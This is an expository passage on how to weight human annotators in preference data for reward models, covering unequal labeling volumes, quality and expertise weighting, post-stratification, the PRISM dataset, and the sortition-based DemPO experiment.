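Reweighting could not make up for examples missing from the data. Earlier in the project, the models often gave exaggerated replies to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly corrected it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. But the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful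 request, because crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful response and continued the conversation from there. Giving these comparisons more weight would have trained the model more strongly to avoid harmful responses without showing it how to reply well.

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because they can first identify the type of request and then score the responses accordingly. A request for help with a bank robbery looks different from a request for help with an essay, so a large enough model can fit both sets of comparisons, and their relative weight matters less. Ana and Ben, however, disagree about answers to the same question, and the prompt doesn't indicate whose judgement the reward model is predicting. A larger model would still have to use one reward gap for both of them, so the weights would matter as much as before.

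## Annotators who label unequal amounts

Ana has 80% of the weight in the pooled loss because she made 80% of the comparisons. Suppose annotator $i$ made $N_i$ of the $n$ comparisons, with an average loss of $\bar\ell_i$. The plain mean over comparisons is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\ell_{ij} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{N_i}{n}\,\bar\ell_i$$

so each person's weight is proportional to output. The annotator mean takes an average within each person first and then across all $K$ people:

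$$L_{\text{annotator}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\ell_{ij}$$

To give every annotator equal weight, the trainer multiplies each comparison's loss by $1/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of comparisons annotator $i$ labeled, and divides the total by $K$, the number of annotators. The expected loss is the same if the trainer instead picks an annotator and then one of that person's comparisons, each time uniformly at random.

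| | Comparisons | Prefers detail | Weight in the comparison mean | Weight in the annotator mean | Weight of one comparison in the annotator mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 90% | 80% | 33% | 0.4% |
| Ben | 15 | 30% | 15% | 33% | 2.2% |
| Cho | 5 | 30% | 5% | 33% | 6.7% |

Support for the detailed answer falls from 0.78 to 0.50, and the reward gap falls from 1.27 to 0. With a gap of 0, the best language model gives a detailed answer exactly as often as the reference model did.

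The annotator mean is exactly 50%, so concise answers don't win even though two of the three people prefer them. Ana's rate is 40 points above 50%, which cancels out Ben's and Cho's rates, each 20 points below. Weighting annotators equally also makes the result less precise, because each of Cho's five comparisons now counts as much as 16 of Ana's.

A cruder alternative is to cap the number of comparisons each annotator can contribute. With a cap of 15, Ana and Ben would each have 43% of the weight and Cho 14%. Support for detail would be 0.56, most of the way from the uncapped figure to the annotator mean, and the developer would pay for 35 comparisons instead of 100.

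### When the two means agree

The mean over comparisons and the mean over annotators agree when the number of comparisons people label is unrelated to their preferences. For example, two annotators might label 40 comparisons each and two others 10 each. If one person in each pair prefers detail 90% of the time and the other 30%, both means are 60%, no matter how large the gap in workload between the pairs.

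For the Bradley-Terry loss, the effect of unequal output takes a simple form. If annotator $i$ prefers detail with probability $p_i$, that person's average loss is $\log(1+e^{\Delta}) - p_i\Delta$. The covariance formula for informative cluster size then gives

$$L_{\text{comparison}}(\Delta) - L_{\text{annotator}}(\Delta) = -\Delta\,\operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{N_i}{\bar N},\, p_i\right) = -0.28\,\Delta$$

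where $\bar N$ is the average number of comparisons per person. Training on the comparison mean is therefore like training on the annotator mean with a bonus of 0.28 for every point by which the reward model favours detail.

The covariance can be zero for one kind of question and large for another. If only a small share of the test questions divide people, changing the weights may barely affect a reward model's overall accuracy.

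### How uneven real pools are

OpenAI hired roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cap on prompts per customer, which did not limit how many rankings one contractor could make.

Early in Anthropic's data collection, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues reviewed these prolific workers' conversations and kept the ones who wrote well, so workers had to produce a lot to be considered for more work. Around 30 "select" workers then received high-priority tasks regularly. About half came from Upwork, where Anthropic paid by the hour, and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that pays per task. The Mechanical Turk half usually supplied 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons, or four to six times as many per person as the Upwork half. Bai and colleagues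 attribute this to the Mechanical Turk workers choosing to do more work and to per-task pay, which rewards quicker conversations.

The rules for which comparisons to include also affected each worker's share of the data. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and the dataset left out every comparison in which they chose the weakest preference. A worker who often found two responses about equally good therefore had less weight than one with firm opinions who labeled as many comparisons.

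The best published figures come from Anthropic's red-teaming project, in which people tried to provoke harmful responses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 50 of 324 workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. These prolific workers averaged about 620 attacks each, and the others about 28. Weighting each person equally would cut the prolific group's share from 80% to 15%.

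In a pool this uneven, the two means can differ by chance alone. Suppose the workers' rates of preferring detail have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and no relationship with output. The comparison mean would still typically differ from the annotator mean by about 3 points, and by more if output also varied a lot within the prolific group.

Ganguli and colleagues repeated their analysis with a statistical control for prolific workers, and the main results did not change significantly. This supports their findings about how hard different models are to attack, but it does not show whether prolific workers chose different responses as the more harmful one than other workers did.

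Volunteers' contributions can be just as uneven. In the open project OpenAssistant, more than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 tasks writing, rating and ranking messages. That averages about 46 tasks each, but *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small number of users contributed a significant share. Points and leaderboards rewarded people for completing more tasks. Kilcher and colleagues think the dataset probably over-represents the values and interests of its most active users, and they call for research on how much this matters.

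Few developers publish how many labels each annotator produced, so outsiders usually can't work out how far apart the two means are. They would also need to know what the prolific annotators preferred.

### A check that found little difference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) do compare the two kinds of average on preference data in *Position*, where they argue that many annotations do not express genuine preferences. As part of their evidence, they searched PRISM for people who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

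They sorted the cases by likely cause and calculated the average size of the contradiction, first weighting each case equally and then weighting each annotator equally.

| Probable cause | Cases | Equal weight per case | Equal weight per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
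| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All cases | 44 | 35.0 | 33.2 |

The two averages differ by less than one point in every category, so prolific annotators did not distort these category figures. But over all 44 cases, the averages differ by 1.8 points in the opposite direction. Presumably, giving annotators equal weight also changed how much each category contributed to the total. A developer who checks the weights only within categories could miss such a shift.

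The check has little bearing on reward models because it measures how much people contradict themselves, not which response they prefer. Ana and Ben could contradict themselves by the same amount and still prefer opposite answers. The sample is also small and contains only large contradictions. If most of the annotators contributed a single case, the two averages would have been close whatever those people thought.

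### People and prompts overlap

Annotators differ in what they judge as well as in how much. Suppose 60 of Ana's 80 comparisons are about coding and the rest are about cooking, while all of Ben's and Cho's are about cooking. Giving the three people equal weight then also changes how much each topic counts.

| Rule | Ana's weight | Coding's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison mean | 80% | 60% |
| Annotator mean | 33% | 25% |
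| Equal topics, then equal people within each topic | 67% | 50% |

No set of weights can give each person a third of the total and each topic a half. Only Ana judged coding, so coding can't have more weight than she does.

Annotators with equal total weight can still have unequal weight on individual topics. Under the annotator mean, three quarters of Ana's one-third share goes to coding. She has all the weight on coding but only 11% on cooking, where Ben and Cho have 44% each. Because a reward model can distinguish coding questions from recipes, it could learn Ana's preferences on coding and mostly Ben's and Cho's on cooking. To give everyone equal weight on cooking, the developer has to divide each person's summed loss on cooking by their number of cooking comparisons instead of their total number of comparisons. Equal weight on coding would require collecting coding comparisons from Ben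 and Cho.

Statisticians call two factors crossed when any level of one can occur with any level of the other, as when several annotators judge the same prompt. If every annotator judges every prompt equally often, the design is also balanced, and a mean over comparisons weights all annotators equally and all prompts equally. PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed, is close to balanced. For each of the seven pairs of similar prompts they examined, between 90 and 100 of the 100 annotators had rated both prompts.

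Full crossing, in which every annotator labels every prompt, is expensive. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, so having all 40 contractors rank the responses to each one would have taken 1.3 million rankings. Assigning prompts at random costs much less. It also gives each annotator the same mix of topics on average, so the main imbalance left to correct is that some annotators label more than others.

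Many projects let annotators choose their own topics. In Bai and colleagues' study, workers wrote their own messages to the model and then judged the replies, so each person's recorded preferences were linked to their interests. A second, larger group was given tasks less regularly, and most of those tasks were red-teaming. Weighting everyone equally could therefore have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which the team was trying to set separately. Kilcher and colleagues suggest constraining the conversations, for instance by taking the topic from a random Wikipedia page.

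### Weighting by care

The annotator mean gives Cho a third of the weight even if Cho wasn't paying attention. Many developers would rather give more weight to careful annotators, but high output is a poor sign of care. Ganguli and colleagues found workers who reused a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term for some group, with the term starting with a given letter. Per-task pay encourages this, and a comparison mean then gives the resulting data more weight.

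Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a simple model of annotator commitment. With probability $\eta$, an annotator judges a comparison carefully and chooses the detailed answer with probability $p$. Otherwise the annotator flips a coin. The observed rate of choosing detail is then

$$q = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

Careless annotators sometimes label at random, which pulls the observed rate towards 50%. If everyone has the same underlying preference, giving careful annotators more weight brings the average closer to that preference and reduces the noise from random labels.

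If people disagree, the same weights can make the estimate worse. Suppose Cho judges only half of the comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. Cho's observed rate of 30% then means that Cho's careful judgements favour detail only 10% of the time. The three people's careful preferences average (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3, or 43%, so the group leans towards concise answers. Weighting the observed choices equally gives 50%. Weighting them by commitment, with 1 for Ana and Ben and 0.5 for Cho, gives 54%, which leans towards detail. Cho's random answers had already moved Cho's observed rate closer to 50%, and the lower weight reduces Cho's influence further.

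Restoring the balance between people would require the opposite weighting, in proportion to $1/\eta$. With a weight of 2 for Cho, the average is 45%, on the correct side of the line. But this also amplifies the coin flips, and it cannot work for someone who never pays attention. Weighting by care reduces noise but risks under-representing people who care less about the task and still have opinions.

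### Disagreement that looks like carelessness

Any such scheme needs a measure of care, and the usual one is agreement with an expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues show what it measures. If the expert chooses detail with probability $p_e$, the chance that the two agree is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the expert likes detail as much as Ana does. If Ana and Ben are both perfectly careful, Ana agrees with the expert 82% of the time and Ben 34%. Someone flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so a developer who weighted annotators by their agreement with the expert would give Ben less weight than the coin flipper.

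Bai and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. They had workers review each other's conversations, but workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because sophisticated conversations made it harder to choose between the responses. The team instead spot-checked workers' writing, conjecturing that good writers would also be good judges. This is a form of quality weighting, in which workers who pass get a weight of one and the rest gradually drop out. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and it is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the disagreements came from carelessness or a difference in taste.

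Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether people agree with themselves. Some comparisons appear twice, and the chance of the same answer both times is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. The expert's taste no longer enters the formula, so Ben isn't penalised for disagreeing with anyone. The method works well if $\delta$ is small and similar for everyone, which is less certain. If Ana's 90% and Ben's 30% describe how they would answer the same question on different days, Ana would repeat herself 82% of the time and Ben only 58%, with no difference in care. Self-consistency would then reward firm opinions. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of the ratings on equivalent prompts with different wording were more than 30 points apart, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention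 checks.

They also found that annotators with below-average inconsistency rated prompts as 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the others did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They took this as evidence that inconsistent judgements make the data more permissive.

Another reading is possible, because the measure compared each person's ratings across different prompts on the same theme, not across repeated questions. It calculated how much those ratings varied relative to a random baseline for that person, so someone who rated a mild request and a dangerous one on the same theme very differently would look inconsistent. Either way, filtering for quality changed whose opinion prevailed on nearly one prompt in five. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering or weighting produces better reward models.

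Their proposed loss multiplies each annotator's contribution by a reliability score:

$$L = \sum_i \text{reliability}_i \cdot L_i$$

If $L_i$ is the sum of a person's losses, the number of labels they produce still determines most of their weight, and Ana would need a reliability score below a sixteenth of Cho's to count for less than Cho. If $L_i$ is the mean, people's weights differ only by reliability.

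Weighting annotators by raw speed, another possible measure of care, could penalise quick readers and people who found the choice obvious. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier research to treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. They call the signal noisy and compare response times only within groups, such as one person's answers, because some people are faster than others.

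The annotator mean gives the biggest increase in weight to the annotators who label least, but they label too few comparisons for a developer to measure their commitment reliably. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert check would need roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator. Having annotators repeat comparisons would take fewer, but Cho made only five.

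### Weighting by expertise

The case for unequal weights is strongest when some answers are correct. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for each comparison from a small, trusted target set. They start with equal weights, train a reward model, and calculate how a slight change in each weight would have changed the model's loss on the target set. They adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then repeat the process.

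Their main training data were 155,577 comparisons of models' answers by users of Arena. The target set contained 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, labeled by qualified annotators or by programs that check the answer. On separate test comparisons from the same source as the target set, the loss was 0.663 with equal weights and 0.557 with learned weights. Always predicting 50% would give 0.693, so the equally weighted model had learned very little that carried over to these questions. Another experiment mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The learned weights on these comparisons fell, which undid the damage to the reward model in almost all of the mixtures.

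These large gains count against using equal weights by default for every kind of question. A person who can't follow a proof can say little about whether it is correct. But the method defines a good comparison as one that helps to predict the target set, and it has no term that keeps annotators' shares equal. The target set can be right or wrong about mathematics, but when the choice is between a detailed answer and a concise one, it is another sample of somebody's preferences. If Ana had labelled it, the learned weights would favour comparisons like hers.

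## Matching the annotators to a target population

Giving Ana, Ben and Cho a third of the weight each makes the loss an average over three people. A developer who wants the model to suit a whole country also needs to know how many people each annotator represents. Pollsters have a standard correction for respondents who differ from the public, and it works for annotators too.

### Weighting each group by its share of the population

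The correction is called post-stratification. An analyst sorts the sample into groups by traits such as age and education, then gives everyone in group $s$ the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_s$ is its share of the sample. Suppose that Ana's group makes up 20% of the population, and Ben's and Cho's groups 40% each.

| | Share of population | Share of annotators | Weight of the annotator | Share of the loss for one comparison |
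|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 33% | 0.6 | 0.25% |
| Ben | 40% | 33% | 1.2 | 2.7% |
| Cho | 40% | 33% | 1.2 | 8% |

Support for the detailed answer is now 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the preferred answer changes from detailed to concise. The reward gap is −0.32. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best language model multiplies the odds of a concise answer by about 25.

The town survey also gave 42%, but by dividing by each resident's known chance of being reached. Nobody knows how likely a given member of the public is to become an annotator, so post-stratification compares the sample with a census instead.

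It matters whether $S_s$ counts annotators or comparisons. Dividing by a group's share of the comparisons gives the group the right total weight, but the members who labeled the most comparisons still have the most influence within it. Averaging the loss within each annotator first, as the annotator mean does, avoids this.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested post-stratification on classifiers for offensive language. They assumed a population split evenly between people who readily call a tweet offensive and people who rarely do, and an annotator pool with twice as many of the latter. Post-stratification gives the under-represented type a weight of 1.5 and the other type 0.75. Since the first weight is twice the second, the team used each annotation from the under-represented type twice. To simulate the two types,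 they took 3,000 tweets with 12 real annotations each and raised or lowered the probability of an "offensive" label by 5 to 30 percentage points.

The predictions of classifiers trained on unbalanced pools differed more from the population's actual rates as the shift grew. Duplicating annotations kept the error about as low as using a balanced pool did. But the F1 score, which measures accuracy on yes-or-no labels, hardly differed between the pools. A developer who checks only how often a reward model picks the preferred response could overlook the same problem.

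Hate speech was rarer, and the correction did not help with it, except perhaps on ambiguous tweets. The simulation was also an easy test, because the two types differed in one known respect. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used for the weights correlate with the annotations.

### The annotators in PRISM

Post-stratification requires knowing who the annotators are, and few preference datasets record this in detail. PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), is an exception. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online studies. Participants completed a survey about their background, values and views on how an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: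 two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial.

Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. The participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100, then continued with the highest-scoring model. A developer can turn any two scores for the same message into a comparison. Each score is linked to the participant's anonymous ID and survey answers, so a developer can weight PRISM by person, group or country. PRISM is less useful for disagreements like Ana and Ben's, because the researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the scores.

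For the United States and the United Kingdom, Prolific supplied samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues found that the US sample had too many white and middle-aged people. One reason is that when places for a group fill slowly, such as those for people over 65, Prolific gives them to other groups. Another is that it matches each trait separately, so combinations of traits can still occur in the wrong proportions.

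They then tried to draw 300 people per country in the correct proportions for every combination of the three traits. Some combinations required a fraction of a person, such as 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. Others were empty. The US sample had no Asian women aged 45 to 54, so their weight would have been their population share divided by zero. The rebalanced samples shrank to 230 people in the US and 243 in the UK, and some groups were still about 7 percentage points off.

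Earlier projects had bigger gaps. According to figures compiled by Kirk and colleagues, none of the 28 workers who produced most of Anthropic's early comparisons was 55 or older. One of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered questions about themselves was over 54. Weighting could not have made the first group represent older Americans, and in the second group it would have relied on one person to represent everyone of that age.

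The full PRISM sample is broader, but half its participants were under 35, 59% had a university degree and 65% were white. All of them were crowdworkers with a computer and time for an online study.

### Whether groups prefer different things

Matching annotators to a target population matters only if groups have different preferences. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models separately by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. But rankings from random samples of 100 people were also noisy, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

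They also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When only men from the US sample chose, the whole US sample tended to be less satisfied than when a representative group did. When 100 white people chose, average satisfaction rose, but non-white people were worse off. Even the best model for the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

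A much larger dataset suggests that age matters more than politics or ethnicity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, who work at Prolific, collected judgements on 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 54. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Ranks exaggerate small differences when many models are nearly tied, as they were in the lower half of the ranking, but that applies to all three traits. Age is also the trait on which crowdworker pools are least representative.

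Their analysis avoids the problem of empty combinations by modelling preferences first, as Little and Gelman recommend. It gives each model an overall score plus separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, then combines the results according to census shares. If nobody in the sample has a particular combination, that combination gets the sum of its adjustments. This works if the effects add up, but there are no data from the missing group to check that.

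Petrova and colleagues also found that the share of ties rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. A project that discards ties therefore loses slightly more of older people's judgements, even if it recruits equal numbers of annotators from each age group.

### Drawing a panel by lottery

Citizens' assemblies have to deal with unrepresentative volunteers before anyone votes. Organisers invite people at random, but only a fraction accept, and some groups accept more often than others. In sortition, organisers choose among the volunteers by lottery, with chances that compensate for the imbalance. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues estimate how likely each volunteer was to come forward and design the lottery so that everyone in the population has nearly the same overall chance of a seat.

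Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), a method from 2026, uses a lottery of this kind to choose or weight annotators for DPO. It sets quotas for seven traits so that a panel of 145 people resembles US adults, and each quota can be off by up to 10% of its target. Many panels can meet these quotas, so the LEXIMIN algorithm assigns each panel a probability of being drawn. It chooses the probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection for any annotator as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Annotators with rare combinations of traits may have a higher chance of selection than those from groups with many annotators.

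The conference version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, describes two ways to use the lottery. The hard-panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The soft-panel method keeps everyone's comparisons and weights each annotator by $\pi_i$, the probability that the lottery would select that person. Both methods first average within each annotator.

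The two have the same loss on average. Write $L_i$ for annotator $i$'s mean loss and $k$ for the number of seats. The hard-panel loss for a panel $S$ is

$$L_{\text{hard}}(S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i$$

Annotator $i$ appears in this sum with probability $\pi_i$, so its average over all possible panels is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{hard}}(S)\big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i} = L_{\text{soft}}$$

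The middle step holds because every panel has exactly $k$ members, so the probabilities add up to $k$. The equality is exact for any fixed model parameters, but a model trained on one hard panel may not match the soft-panel model, since each panel has its own best parameters. In practice, DemPO rescales the soft weights within each batch, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Multiplying and dividing by a probability

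The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides by an inclusion probability, the chance that a member of the population enters the data. DemPO's soft panel multiplies by an inclusion probability, but this is the chance that someone already in the data gets a seat on the panel. The formulas are consistent because the two probabilities refer to different events.

Suppose a population of 1,000 has 200 people like Ana and 800 like Ben and Cho. Of those who sign up as annotators, 12 are like Ana and 8 are like Ben and Cho. A panel of five that matches the population needs one person like Ana and four like Ben and Cho.

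| | Like Ana | Like Ben and Cho |
|---|---|---|
| People in the population | 200 | 800 |
| Annotators | 12 | 8 |
| Chance of becoming an annotator | 6% | 1% |
| Seats on the panel | 1 | 4 |
| Annotator's chance of a seat | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Overall chance of a seat | 0.5% | 0.5% |

People like Ana are six times as likely to become annotators, and the lottery makes them a sixth as likely to get a seat. Multiplying by the chance of a seat therefore has the same effect as dividing by the chance of becoming an annotator. Both give 42% support for detail, compared with 66% if all 20 annotators count equally.

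The general rule for separate groups is short. If $n$ people sign up, group $s$ has $nS_s$ annotators competing for $kP_s$ seats, so

$$\pi_i = \frac{kP_s}{nS_s} = \frac{k}{n}\,w_s$$

In this simple case, soft-panel weights are post-stratification weights multiplied by a constant. With seven overlapping quotas, no such formula exists, and LEXIMIN's probabilities can differ from the weights a pollster would calculate.

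Dividing by $\pi_i$ after drawing a hard panel would be a mistake here. The panellist like Ana would count as 12 people and each of the others as 2. This Horvitz-Thompson weighting would correctly estimate the average over the 20 annotators, bringing support for detail back to 66%, but those annotators are the wrong population.

### The DemPO experiment

The DemPO experiments used three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on comparisons from PRISM. Besides the hard and soft panels, they included training on the full dataset without weights and on PRISM's rebalanced US sample. Each run had 3,538 updates, enough for two passes over the full dataset, so runs on the smaller datasets repeated their comparisons more often.

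The evaluation required a statement of public values that did not come from PRISM. It used 75 principles from an earlier project in which about 1,000 US adults, chosen to be broadly representative, proposed rules for an AI model and voted on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the answers from the four trained models and the untrained one, five times per question. The table shows how many of the other four models each 8-billion-parameter model beat on average.

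| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Passes over the data | Models beaten (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| Rebalanced US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full dataset, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The hard-panel model beat the unweighted model with probability 0.618 (95% interval 0.602 to 0.634), and the soft-panel model beat it with probability 0.520 (0.506 to 0.534). The order was the same at all three model sizes, and the soft panel's lead over the unweighted model was largest at 8 billion parameters.

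DemPO concludes that a more representative set of annotators brings the model closer to the public's values. The soft-panel result is the more direct test of weighting, because it uses the same annotators and number of passes as the unweighted run. Its advantage over a coin flip is 2 percentage points. The longer of two answers won 53.7% of the time across the whole evaluation, so even a small difference in typical length could produce an advantage of that size.

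The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the population weights. The soft panel multiplies by $\pi_i$ and also divides each annotator's total by $N_i$, the number of comparisons that person made, while the unweighted run does neither. A run with only the division by $N_i$ would have separated the two. PRISM asked everyone for six conversations, so the division probably changed less than it would in a pool with a few very prolific workers. But the effect is also small, so the division could still account for some of it.

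### Why the hard panel did better

The hard panel's lead is too large to dismiss in this way. But the proof shows that the hard-panel loss, averaged over possible panels, equals the soft-panel loss, so the lead cannot come from targeting a better population. Something about this particular panel, or about training on fewer people, must have helped.

The number of passes through the training data could explain the ranking of the four trained models, which follows it. Hard-panel training made about 20 passes and soft-panel training made two. The hard-panel model's parameters also moved further from their starting point. The developers therefore retrained the two small-data models with fewer updates, so that their parameters moved about as far as the others', but the ranking stayed the same.

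This rules out the distance travelled as the main explanation. Repetition may also have contributed, since the shortened hard-panel run still made between 12 and 13 passes over its data. But repetition cannot explain the whole lead. The original run on the rebalanced US sample also made about 12 passes, yet it led the unweighted model by only 0.17 in Bradley-Terry scores, compared with 0.42 for the shortened hard-panel run. A run on 145 randomly picked annotators, with the same number of updates, would have shown how much of the lead came from meeting the quotas.

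Luck might also explain the result, because the developers drew only one panel. Kirk and colleagues had found that samples of 100 people from PRISM gave noisy rankings of models, and a panel of 145 is not much larger. The intervals around 0.618 cover only how the result might vary with other questions. A second panel or training run could change it by more.

The panellists' nationalities also count against the straightforward interpretation. The panel's quotas described US adults, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the US sample and another 27 were in the UK, so a Nigerian or South African could fill a place meant for a Black American. The rebalanced US sample contained only US participants, and the principles came from the US public, yet the hard panel won. Either matching seven traits matters more than living in the country, or the lead has little to do with representation.

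These numbers can show only a limited amount about people because the judge was GPT-5.2. Its rankings were mostly consistent when it ranked the same answers again, but a judge can be consistently wrong. It judged how well an answer fitted a principle such as fairness, and nobody asked the public whether they agreed. The test also gives a model higher scores for following principles that had gone through a public vote, which tells us little about questions on which the public is split.

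The later *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* adds more weighting functions, more panel sizes and a second dataset. It concludes that the correction is useful but depends on the dataset. The hard panel gave the best result on PRISM, while the soft panel was more competitive where a hard panel would have discarded much better data. This conclusion is more cautious than the original claim and fits the evidence better.

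Regardless of these results, drawing a hard panel before labelling starts would reduce the number of annotators needed from 1,394 to 145. In the DemPO experiment, all the comparisons already existed, so the hard panel only discarded data.

### Who chooses the population

These methods all take the target shares $P_s$ as given. DemPO's target was US adults, although the same model might serve people anywhere. A developer could instead target the model's current users, the people it affects, or everyone in the countries where it is sold.

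The choice of target population can matter more than any correction. Suppose that each of the town's 200 daily users, who mostly prefer detailed answers, sends 20 messages for every one from an occasional user. Counting each resident once gives 42% support for detail, while counting each message once gives 80%. For someone who wants to satisfy as many requests as possible, the 78% from Ana, Ben and Cho's pooled comparisons would have been nearly right without correction.

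A company has reasons to prefer the second count, since heavy users are often its best customers, but a government service would struggle to defend it. Statistical methods can help hit either target, but they give no reason to choose one over the other. *Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, treats such technical decisions as value judgements about whose preferences matter.

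Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues observe in *EGGROLL-IPO* that the leading AI companies align their models to documents they write themselves instead of to the preferences of the populations they serve. They consider this an organisational choice that the technology doesn't require. Reweighting annotators would change little at such a company unless the annotators also had a say in the documents.

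After choosing a target population, developers still have to decide how to handle disagreements within it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which simulates juries of annotators using PRISM, finds that both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule can change the outcome substantially, especially if the jurors disagree. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), Kim, Zhang and colleagues instead make the model's behaviour proportional to the population's opinions.

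### Demographics and values

Quotas use traits such as age and ethnicity because censuses record them, but no census records whether people like detailed answers. If the quota traits predict such preferences poorly, a panel can match the country on every trait and still not share its preferences.

PRISM tested whether people's traits predicted the topics they raised, and 11% of the relationships were statistically significant at the 1% level. That is more than chance would produce, but most traits did not noticeably predict most topics. People with different backgrounds often asked the same things. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Even when people asked the same question, they disagreed about the answers.

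Older participants talked more about elections and travel, so giving these participants more weight also gives those topics more weight. The same overlap between people and prompts arose when Ana was the only one to judge coding.

A developer could use more informative traits, such as political views or how often someone uses a chatbot, if reliable population figures exist for them. But each additional trait makes it harder to fill every quota. Kirk and colleagues report that matching their sample to the census on three traits made it smaller, and therefore less representative in ways that nobody had measured. This problem is worse with a panel of 145 people.

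### People who never become annotators

Post-stratification assumes that the annotators in a group resemble the members of that group who did not take part. Suppose Ben's and Cho's groups are evenly divided between detailed and concise answers, but people who like concise answers are 2.3 times as likely to sign up. The annotators from these groups will favour detail only 30% of the time. True support for detailed answers in the population is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58%, but the weighted estimate is still 42%, even though every group has the right share.

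The covariance formula for unweighted surveys now applies inside each group. With $\operatorname{Cov}_s$ for a covariance over the members of group $s$, $\pi_i$ for a person's chance of ending up in the data and $\bar\pi_s$ for its average in the group, the remaining bias is approximately

$$\sum_s P_s \operatorname{Cov}_s\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\bar\pi_s},\, y_i\right)$$

In the example this is 0.8 × (−0.2), or −16 percentage points. Weighting has removed the differences between groups in who signs up, but not those within groups.

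Some of these differences come from dropout. In PRISM, 104 of the 1,500 participants filled in the survey but had no conversations, so their traits are known but their preferences are missing. Citizens' assemblies also lose members, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortiton* proposes choosing panels that should remain balanced after some members drop out. DemPO's lottery could choose only among the people who stayed, because the dropouts had already happened.

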